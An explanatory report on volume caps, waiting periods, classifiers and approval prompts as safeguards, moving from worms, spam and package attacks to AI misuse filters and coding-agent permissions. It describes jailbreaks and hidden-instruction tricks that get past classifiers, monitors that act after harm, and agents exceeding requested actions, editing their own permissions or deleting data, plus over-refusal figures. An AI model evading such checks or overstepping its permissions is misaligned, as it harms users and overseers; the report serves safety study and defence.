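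If a program tries *r* new machines a second and the throttle removes one connection a second from the queue, the queue grows by *r* − 1 connections a second and should fill in about 100/(*r* − 1) seconds. For a worm that tries 20 machines a second, the formula gives 5.3 seconds, which is close to the measured time. The fastest worms filled the queue sooner than predicted.

| Program | Attempts per second | Time until the throttle blocked it | Connections that got out |
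|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 s | 1 |
| SQL Slammer | 850 | 0.02 s | 0 |

Nimda and SQL Slammer were real worms. The paper's text puts Nimda's rate higher than its table does, at around 200 a second.

Ordinary users barely noticed the throttle because their machines often make no more than one connection a second to machines they haven't contacted recently. Their queues rarely held more than a handful of connections, and people often don't notice a short wait. Researchers who ran the throttle on their own machines reported no problems. When Twycross and Williamson tested recorded traffic from HP's network in a simulator, the simulated throttle flagged none of the legitimate traffic as a worm. They called these results preliminary, and the recordings came from a single company. A program that must contact new machines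 all day, such as a web crawler, would need a looser limit.

The throttle restricts only outgoing connections, so a machine with one can still catch a worm. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on a network of 16 vulnerable machines and repeated each test ten times. Without throttles, the worm infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it. With throttles on three quarters, it infected about half of the machines in the same time and had still not infected all of them after 70 minutes. It could not spread when every machine had a throttle.

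The arithmetic of R helps to explain why partial coverage did so little. If an infected machine would normally infect ten others, putting throttles on half of all machines lowers the average only to about five, and coverage has to exceed 90 percent before R falls below 1. Worm traffic fell more steadily, by about a quarter when a quarter of machines had throttles and by more than half when half did. Much of the benefit therefore goes to other people's machines, which gives each owner less reason to install a throttle.

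### Greylisting

Spam is a harder case because some legitimate mail also comes from senders new to the recipient's server. Greylisting makes those senders try twice. In *Email Greylisting*, Kucherawy and Crocker (2012) explain that the server answers the first attempt with a temporary error and records it. They recommend recording the sender's network address, the return address and the first recipient. If the same combination comes back between one minute and 24 hours later, the server accepts the message and lets later mail from that network address through.

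Ordinary mail software retries automatically, but much spam software moves on to the next recipient on its list, because spammers care more about volume than about delivering any one message. According to CircleID, about two thirds of the network addresses in one mail operator's logs never retried successfully. This counts network addresses, so it doesn't show how much spam the rule stopped.

In a laboratory test, Pagani, De Astis and colleagues (2016) ran 11 samples of spam malware against a mail server that used greylisting (*Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*). The samples came from the families responsible for 93 percent of the spam sent in 2014 by botnets, which are networks of infected computers. Greylisting stopped every message from Cutwail and from two versions of Darkmailer, which together accounted for about 57 percent of botnet spam and 43 percent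 of all spam.

Greylisting did not stop Kelihos, which sent 36 percent of botnet spam. Kelihos waited at least 300 seconds, the default wait in popular greylisting software, before trying again. In a test with a six-hour wait, it kept retrying and eventually delivered its messages. A longer wait would therefore have delayed legitimate mail without stopping Kelihos.

Even a five-minute wait disrupted legitimate mail. Pagani and colleagues examined the logs of a university department whose mail server imposed that wait on unknown senders. Only half of the delayed messages arrived within ten minutes, and some took more than 50, although an unknown share of these messages were spam. Half of the ten webmail providers they tested sent retries from more than one network address, which can make a retry look like mail from a new unknown sender. With the wait set to six hours, two of the ten failed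 to deliver, and AOL stopped retrying after about half an hour.

Administrators reduce these delays by exempting large providers and other known senders. Kucherawy and Crocker say that most mail comes from such senders, so after a while greylisting affects only a small proportion of it. They also warn that spammers can try to exploit an exemption.

Greylisting can also help against spammers who retry, because their addresses may be on a blacklist by then. This depends on someone identifying them during the delay.

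Pagani and colleagues also tested "nolisting", in which a domain lists a primary mail server that does not work and a secondary one that does. Proper mail software tries the secondary server when the primary fails. Kelihos tried only the primary, so nolisting stopped it, while Cutwail and Darkmailer got through. No family could get past both nolisting and greylisting, even though greylisting was then about twelve years old. Spammers had adapted, but more slowly and less completely than critics of greylisting assumed.

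### Order limits and market halts

A malfunctioning trading program has no motive to get around a limit, but it can lose a lot of money before anyone stops it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, requiring brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to maintain controls that limit their financial exposure (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

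According to SEC staff guidance, the controls should block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold, and reject single orders that exceed price or size limits. The rule's text, which LegalFix reproduces, extends the price and size limits to orders placed "over a short period of time" and covers apparent duplicates. It calls for "appropriate" thresholds rather than one figure for every broker.

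Knight Capital, a trading firm in New Jersey, lacked such limits when its order router malfunctioned on August 1, 2012. Certain orders triggered a defect that kept the router from recognising when orders had been filled, according to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router sent four million orders in 45 minutes and traded more than 397 million shares, according to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). The errors cost the firm more than $460 million and nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

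The router sent nearly 19,000 orders for each customer order, at an average of about 1,500 a second. A check on the size of each order might have passed them all. A limit of 100 orders per customer order would have stopped the router after 21,200 orders, or about 14 seconds at the average rate, without anyone having to find the defect first.

Rule 15c3-5 already applied to Knight. The SEC (2013) found that the firm lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. The case is good evidence that a trading program without limits can do damage quickly, but it doesn't show how often brokers' limits prevent such losses.

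A limit can also fail because it covers too little. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, describes firms that rely on separate control systems and never check the total across them. Such a firm can miss a customer who sends excessive messages through several connections or trading venues. Other firms wrongly exclude some order types from their checks.

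Unlike limits on each broker, a market-wide halt begins when a share index falls steeply. It gives people time to assess the news and check their programs, and is the model for "circuit breakers" on social networks. But traders who expect a halt may sell early for fear of being unable to sell once it begins. If enough traders do this, they push the index towards the threshold that triggers the halt.

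In January 2016, China introduced a rule for halting trading across the market, then suspended it within days amid concern that traders were rushing to sell before a halt began. Prices were already falling, so it is unclear how much of the selling the rule caused. A limit that is always in force, like Williamson's throttle, gives people no reason to rush to act before it starts.

### Waiting periods for software packages

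Most software depends on packages, pieces of code that other programmers publish in online registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can publish a malicious new version of a popular package, and automated tools may fetch it within minutes. In September 2025 an attacker did this to chalk, debug and around a dozen other npm packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions stayed online for about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*.

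A cooldown is a waiting period during which a package manager ignores a newly published version. The programmer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025 after comparing ten recent attacks. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that in eight of them, the attacker had less than a week to spread the malicious code after publishing it. A seven-day cooldown would have blocked most of the ten attacks.

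Later data support Woodruff. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 that used stolen credentials to publish malicious releases. The 41 releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. Those 40 were all removed within two and a half days, so a three-day wait would have done as well as a seven-day one in this sample. The removal time of the other release is unknown.

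Santos-Grueiro also tested an optional rule in pnpm, a tool that installs JavaScript packages. The rule refuses a release if it carries weaker evidence of where it came from than an earlier release did. It flagged only 17 of the 41 malicious releases, and the attackers could have got 15 of those past it by adding evidence. It also blocked installation of 7.6 percent of recently updated packages, mostly because maintainers had published fixes for older versions by hand. The wait alone was much more effective, but the rule caught all five releases that outlasted a one-day wait.

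All these figures describe attacks that someone discovered and reported. Santos-Grueiro also left out attackers who control a project's automated publishing system. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against a compromised build system, a maintainer who sabotages a package, or a backdoor that lies dormant. A patient attacker could also easily wait out a week-long cooldown. The 2024 backdoor in the compression software XZ Utils, for example, followed a long campaign to win its maintainer's trust (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*).

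Many tools now offer a waiting period for new releases. Willison (2026) lists five package tools that added or improved the option between October 2025 and February 2026, including pip for Python and npm's own installer. GitHub added one to Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, in July 2025 and has since made three days the default. Some waits have exceptions. Since version 11, pnpm has waited one day by default, but it still installs a release less than a day old if no older one meets the project's requirements.

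### Delayed fixes and other people's discoveries

A wait also delays security fixes. Attackers can study a published fix to learn how to exploit the flaw in systems that haven't installed it, so even a few days' delay can matter. Dependabot therefore exempts security updates from its default wait.

An exemption for security fixes helps only if the tool can identify them in time. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) measured the time between a fix and GitHub's review of its security notice. The median was two days for notices that began in GitHub repositories and 28 days for those from the US National Vulnerability Database. A tool that relied on these reviews would hold back most fixes in the second group for the full three days. Still, Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research in which many developers were unaware of security notices or reluctant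 to act on them, so for many projects the wait would add little to the existing delay.

Paterson also objects, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, that if victims are the ones who discover attacks, people who wait are using everyone else as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". If everyone waited a week, victims would start noticing attacks a week later. In *on dependency cooldowns* (2025), the blogger insanitybit also doubts that waiting is a real solution to malicious packages, and concedes only that it is easy.

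GitHub answers that maintainers, security researchers and automated scanners can find malicious code during the wait. Scanners can examine a release as soon as it is published, even if no one has installed it. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how many attacks scanners and researchers find before there are any victims, which can't be determined from removal times alone.

Those removal times also come from a period when few projects waited before updating. Tanaka and colleagues found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot, or about 9 percent, had adopted a cooldown by the end of April 2026. Dependabot now waits by default, so malicious releases may stay online longer if victims used to discover many of them. If removal times stay at a few hours, Paterson's objection will look much weaker.

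Paterson would prefer registries to hold new uploads in a queue before releasing them to anyone. This would end the free-riding, because nobody could install a release early. But the registry would need its own way to recognise urgent security fixes, and scanners and researchers would have to find attacks without help from victims.

### What attackers lose by slowing down

A limit can stop harmful programs with little effect on ordinary use if those programs need to act faster or make more new contacts than ordinary users do. The Nimda worm tried to contact at least 120 machines a second, while an ordinary machine often contacted no more than one new machine in that time. The difference was far smaller on WhatsApp, where false and harmless viral messages spread in chains of almost the same length.

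The difference also has to remain after attackers adapt. A worm that tried only one new machine a second would never fill the throttle's queue, but it would need two minutes to try as many machines as Nimda tried in one second. Its author could avoid the block only by making the worm much slower, which would give people more time to write a signature. Kelihos lost very little by waiting five minutes, because most spam is just as valuable to the sender five minutes later.

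A malicious package release has to be new, so a three-day wait on new releases gives scanners and researchers time to inspect it. Getting past them is harder than resending an email, but a well-hidden backdoor can go unnoticed for that long. The wait also delays ordinary updates, which is usually acceptable unless they fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

Speed limits are much less effective when a single action is enough to cause the harm, as when an AI agent deletes a company's database with one command.

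## When a limit works better than an unreliable classifier

A classifier can stop a single harmful action, but only if it recognises the action as harmful. When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier flags far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

Suppose an AI company receives 10 million requests in a day, and 100 of them are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

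| | Flagged and blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 95 | 5 |
| 9,999,900 harmless requests | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

Only about one flag in a thousand is right. More generally, if a share *b* of requests is harmful, and the classifier flags a share *d* of the harmful requests and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the share of flags that are right is:

*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

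Raising *d* from 95 to 100 percent would stop five more harmful requests but barely change this share. For half of the flags to be right, *f* would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 105,000. *Censorship Resistance* (2014) describes the same problem for internet censors: if a filter's false positive rate is as high as the share of traffic the censor is looking for, much of what it catches is other traffic.

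For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to regenerate the last answer in past ChatGPT conversations, and had a program label the results. It estimated that 8.6 answers in 100,000 would break its rules on harassment. At that base rate, about one flag in 120 from the example classifier would be right. OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, so the base-rate problem also makes base rates hard to measure.

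A classifier can be worth using even if most of what it flags is harmless. The one in the example blocks about 1,050 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. That ratio would be far too high for a junk mail filter, but reasonable when the filter is blocking instructions that could help someone release a pathogen.

### How much harm a cap leaves

A cap's effect depends on how concentrated the harm is. Let *s* be the share of harm that comes from accounts above the cap, *v* the average number of actions those accounts take in a day, and *c* the cap. The share of harm left is:

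(1 − *s*) + *s* × *c* / *v*

If accounts that average 500 actions a day cause 80 percent of the harm, a cap of 20 actions a day leaves 0.2 + 0.8 × 20/500, or about 23 percent, of the harm.

The formula assumes that nobody uses extra accounts to get around the limit. A person with 25 accounts could still take 500 actions a day. It also assumes that every action does equal harm. A scammer limited to 20 messages may save them for the most likely victims, and the cap would then prevent less harm than the formula predicts.

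A cap doesn't reduce the harm from accounts that stay below it, so at least 1 − *s* of the harm remains, where *s* is the share from accounts that would exceed the cap. In the Stop the Steal groups on Facebook, for example, completely blocking the few most active inviters would still have left 70 percent of the invitations.

The example classifier catches 95 percent of harmful requests, so it does better than this cap. The cap would do better if the classifier caught less than 77 percent, which could happen if attackers learned to fool it. Attackers can't get around the cap by rewording their requests.

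The cap can also block more harmless requests than the classifier does. Suppose the 10 million requests come from a million accounts, and 1 percent of those accounts make 50 harmless requests a day. A cap of 20 blocks 30 requests from each of them. That is 300,000 in total, three times as many as the classifier wrongly blocks. However, heavy users can plan around a cap they know about, whereas false positives are hard to predict.

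### Three ways harm depends on volume

The formula fits some harms much better than others:

| How harm depends on volume | Examples | Effect of cutting 500 actions to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| It grows with each item | Spam, harassment, mass scams | Up to 96% less harm |
| It needs a minimum volume | Flooding a public comment process | Prevents the harm or only delays it |
| One output or action is enough | A dangerous instruction, a deleted database | Almost none |

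A scammer who reaches 20 people instead of 500 will probably find about 4% as many victims. The harm from harassment is less proportional to the number of messages, because the first threat may do more harm than the twentieth.

Besides caps, measures that rely on judging content or accounts can also reduce high-volume harms. In *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026) studied Twitter's use of removals, reduced visibility and warnings against health misinformation. They note that bots can make false claims look more popular than they are. Most of the measures had effects on bots that lasted for years, although they may not have deterred human users.

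When harm requires a minimum volume of content, the period that a cap covers can matter as much as its size. Suppose 10,000 fake comments are enough to swamp a government consultation, and a campaign has 100 accounts. If each account posts 500 comments a day, the campaign needs about five hours. A cap of 20 a day extends that to five days, which makes little difference if the consultation lasts two months. A cap of 20 comments per account for the whole consultation would limit the campaign to 2,000, too few to swamp it.

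A cap does almost nothing when one action is enough to cause the harm, because the first action is always within the limit. It can help if a person needs many attempts to get one dangerous answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 percent, that chance is 99 percent for 500 attempts and 18 percent for 20. But a cap of 20 attempts a day still allows 500 attempts in 25 days. If *p* is 20 percent, at least one of the first 20 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

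OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests that someone trying to cause severe biological harm would probably need repeated, tailored help with several steps rather than a single answer. For cyberattacks, OpenAI estimates that meaningful help takes dozens to hundreds of turns. A cap on turns could in principle cut off such help, but a programmer fixing an ordinary bug may need just as many. OpenAI instead creates what it calls "meaningful friction" against biological misuse through refusals, blocks and bans, all of which depend on judging content.

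### How often current classifiers are wrong

On ordinary traffic, the best published false positive rates are now far below the 1 percent in the example. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards, from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also made the model refuse another 0.38 percent of harmless queries and raised computing costs by 23.7 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledges that these increases made the system less practical to deploy.

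The newer system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries during a month of real use. At that rate, the company in the example would wrongly refuse about 5,000 of its 10 million requests instead of 100,000. If the system also caught 95 of the 100 harmful requests, the company would refuse only about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped.

These averages hide large differences between users. The first system wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of questions from a general chemistry test but 26 percent of those from a graduate-level one. A chemist would have been wrongly flagged much more often than the 0.38 percent average. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors, so *Constitutional Classifiers* attributes them mainly to limited capability rather than to a basic flaw in the method.

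Error rates are also much higher on difficult test cases than in ordinary traffic. OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 monitoring system on deliberately hard biology and cybersecurity cases. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used its BioTIER test to check whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and answer harmless ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reported those for GPT-6 Astra.

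| System | Harmful items missed | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers | 4.4% of jailbreak attempts | 0.38% of live queries |
| GPT-5.6 monitor, biology | 5.2% | — |
| GPT-5.6 monitor, cybersecurity | 19.4% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on BioTIER | 34% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra on BioTIER | 17% | 4.7% |

The BioTIER figures count both the model's own refusals and blocks by separate safeguards, so they do not measure a classifier alone. The answers counted as misses also vary in how dangerous they are.

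From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the share of dangerous requests missed fell by half, but the share of harmless requests refused rose nearly fivefold. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* similarly found that the models that refused dangerous requests most often also refused more permissible ones. Most of the wrongly refused questions were close to dangerous topics, so SecureBio thinks a clearer boundary could reduce both kinds of error.

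LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of models and agent software and concluded that current safeguards are insufficient. In one comparison, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused at most 19.6 percent of the tasks designed to be dangerous. This estimate is preliminary, because automatic filters blocked so many requests that few were left for the models to accept or refuse.

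### Choosing which errors to accept

Anthropic accepted many false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse could be catastrophic. The system sent blocked queries to a less capable model instead of refusing them, which made each false positive less disruptive. Even so, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science from 93 percent to 56 percent.

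In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reduced these biology diversions by about 85 percent. The classifier still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

The company made a similar choice in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. After Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that stopped that technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide margin but reduced false positives compared with Fable 5's launch.

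A volume cap could not replace this margin, because the company fears that a few answers could do enormous damage. The margin would make much less sense for spam, since letting one more message through does little harm.

Government testers have reached different verdicts on different companies' safeguards. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute found cybersecurity jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. The testers had information about the safeguards that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to reveal similar ones. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

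A classifier that catches 95 percent of harmful requests overall may catch almost none from a person who has found a reliable jailbreak. People can also split a harmful task into parts that look harmless on their own. A cap still limits how much these people can do, although one or two successes may be enough to cause the harm.

### A theoretical limit on filters

Better classifiers may never remove the need for other protections. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some AI models, no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

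It uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. In one version, the creator multiplies two large prime numbers to get *n*, chooses a number *r* and a large number of steps *t*, and sets this as the problem:

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

"Mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Someone who doesn't know the two primes has to square *r* *t* times in a row, and extra computers don't speed this up. The creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

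Ball and colleagues consider a harmful instruction locked inside such a puzzle. A model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter cannot solve it, and so cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The company could use a filter as powerful as the model, but it would then have to decide whether to trust the filter, and it would have little reason to keep using the untrusted model.

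A second proof shows that a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient output filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The harm in these cases depends on consequences that the filter can't observe. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain clients.

Both proofs show that such models can exist, not that any company has built one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct behave in contrived ways, but argue that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. A filter that can't catch every possible harmful prompt may still catch 95 percent of the ones people send.

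The proofs also apply only to filters without access to the model's internals. The newer systems at Anthropic and OpenAI fall partly outside the proofs' scope because some of their classifiers use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Ball and colleagues argue that safety requires this kind of access, but they do not prove that it is enough.

The proofs do not apply to a cap, because a cap does not have to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. For the same reason, it would let the first hidden instruction through.

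### Combining limits with judgment

A cap and a classifier can each reduce the harm that the other lets through. If the cap leaves 23 percent of the harm and the classifier misses 5 percent of what remains, about 1 percent is left. If attackers learn to get 80 percent of their requests past the classifier, the two together leave about 19 percent, compared with 80 percent for the classifier alone. This assumes that the classifier works equally well on heavy and light users, but the heaviest abusers may also be the best at fooling it.

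A cap also limits how many messages an account can send while a slower reviewer investigates it. Suppose investigators need two days to recognise a scam account. At 500 messages a day, the account can send 1,000 before they close it, but under a cap of 20 a day it can send 40. The investigators can use evidence from many conversations, which a classifier that must decide within seconds may not have. OpenAI already sends some accounts for deeper automated or human review when they pass certain risk thresholds.

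A company could also use volume to decide which accounts to review. Suppose 100 of a million accounts are harmful, and 80 of those are among the 10,000 most active. A classifier that catches 95 percent of harmful accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones would flag about 10,100 accounts if it checked them all, and fewer than 1 percent of those would be harmful. If it checked only the 10,000 most active accounts, it would flag about 175, and 76 of them would be harmful. It would miss 24 harmful accounts instead of five, so this works best for harms that grow with volume.

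A second, more careful check can reduce false positives without a cap. In Anthropic's newer system, a classifier that uses little compute checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. If both had the error rates in the first example and made mistakes independently, the second would reduce the 100,000 false flags to about 1,000. One flag in 12 would then be right, but the system would miss ten harmful requests instead of five. Real classifiers probably make some of the same mistakes, especially on questions close to dangerous topics, so the improvement would be smaller.

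A short pause can give a second check time to run. When OpenAI's activation classifiers detect signs of a harmful answer, the system stops showing the answer to the user until a separate check has finished. If the answer is harmless, the user has only had to wait. The pause is not content-neutral, because the first classifier triggers it.

OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour by AI agents runs alongside the agent's work without delaying it. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. A fixed wait before every irreversible action would give the monitor more time, but it would also delay harmless deletions and payments.

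## Approval prompts for AI agents

An approval prompt makes an AI agent wait for a person to approve its next action. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code and proposes a command. The program that connects the agent to the computer shows the command to the programmer before running it. If the programmer approves, the program runs it and returns the output to the agent. If the programmer refuses, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. Some tools, including OpenAI's Codex, also let people approve similar actions for the rest of the session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026).

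Approval prompts often give the programmer little information. Most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, and some ask "Allow this action?" with no details, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A preview of the changed lines can make a file edit easier to judge, but the text of a command may not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

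A prompt before every action is content-neutral because a person, not the software, judges which actions are harmful. Waiting for an answer always slows the agent, but the prompt prevents a harmful action only if the person reads it, recognises the danger and refuses.

### Deciding when to ask

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before running any command or changing any file unless the user had chosen otherwise, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This design is the simplest and produces the most prompts.

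Other systems ask for approval only before fixed types of action, such as deleting, paying or publishing. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes coding agents that help scientists run large computations. The agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory or submitting a computation. One reason is that an agent could otherwise edit its own configuration file and change what it is allowed to do.

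A rule like this depends on what an action does, so it isn't strictly content-neutral, but software can apply it without judging whether a particular action is harmful. Sorting actions into types can be difficult when an agent has hundreds of tools. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) used a language model to sort tools by their descriptions. In a simulated test of rules that banned one type of action, the system missed 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others.

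A third design uses a classifier to check each action in context. If an action looks suspicious, the classifier can block it or send it to the user for approval.

Yan compared the three designs in a study of 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, a calendar and an airport trip. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The figure for blocked actions in the last row is calculated from Yan's counts.

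| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on every action | 18 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Classifier chooses when to ask | 10 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| User's own rules for four types of action | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

The classifier had referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so users themselves approved the 46 percent that went through. People who wrote their own rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who had to decide on every action approved only 40 percent, even though they saw more prompts.

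Fewer prompts therefore did not make people stricter in this study. However, some approvals were sensible. In the group that saw every action, 88 percent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, a call nobody had requested but few people would mind. Assignment to the groups was also not fully random, because Yan put all the later recruits in the group that wrote rules.

### How people respond to frequent prompts

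Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97 percent in August. These rates could reflect approval fatigue, the tendency to approve prompts without reading them once they become frequent. They don't prove it, because a user who checked every command carefully would also approve 97 percent if 97 percent were harmless.

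Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests to carry out an action. This suggests that people read plans more closely, although they may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach.

Many users avoid prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users ran about 20 percent of their sessions with full automatic approval, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent of theirs. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

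Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent rather than a loss of interest. New users check each action before it runs and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. Watching can work well when a long task is heading in the wrong direction, but it is little help against a command that deletes a database in less than a second.

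By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of 290 reports about agents and files involved automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that did not tell the user enough. Some users knew the risk but did not want to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Reports like these can't show how often a prompt prevented an accident.

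In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they approve the actions of AI agents. Of these developers, 64 percent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21 percent said they did so, and for using the internet or connected services, 36 percent did.

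Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not significantly more careful about its actions. Sixty-one percent of these developers often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers. This is a problem because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of neither. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample came from social media and a paid survey platform, and participants reported their own behaviour, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general.

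Earlier research on security warnings gives reason to expect that people will approve agents' requests carelessly. Wu and colleagues cite studies which found that people pay less attention to a warning as it is repeated, and that they monitor automated systems less closely when busy with other tasks. A coding agent's prompts appear repeatedly, usually while the developer is trying to do something else. But *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval can have several causes, including habit, fatigue and the need to keep working. To distinguish inattention from justified approval, researchers have to show people a prompt that they clearly ought to refuse.

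### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic reported such a test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic calls them "clearly dangerous" but gives no examples or definition.

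The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The full breakdown follows from these totals and the number of cases in which the two disagreed:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 5 percent of the commands that the classifier missed, so in this test they added very little protection.

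The testers also blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue with AI agents so far, although the drop may partly reflect that people who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared.

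Fatigue during the session explains only part of the result, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Some may already have had the habit of clicking "approve". Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment. A developer whose own company's data is at risk might pay more attention. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones each side would have blocked.

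Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Users had chosen their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

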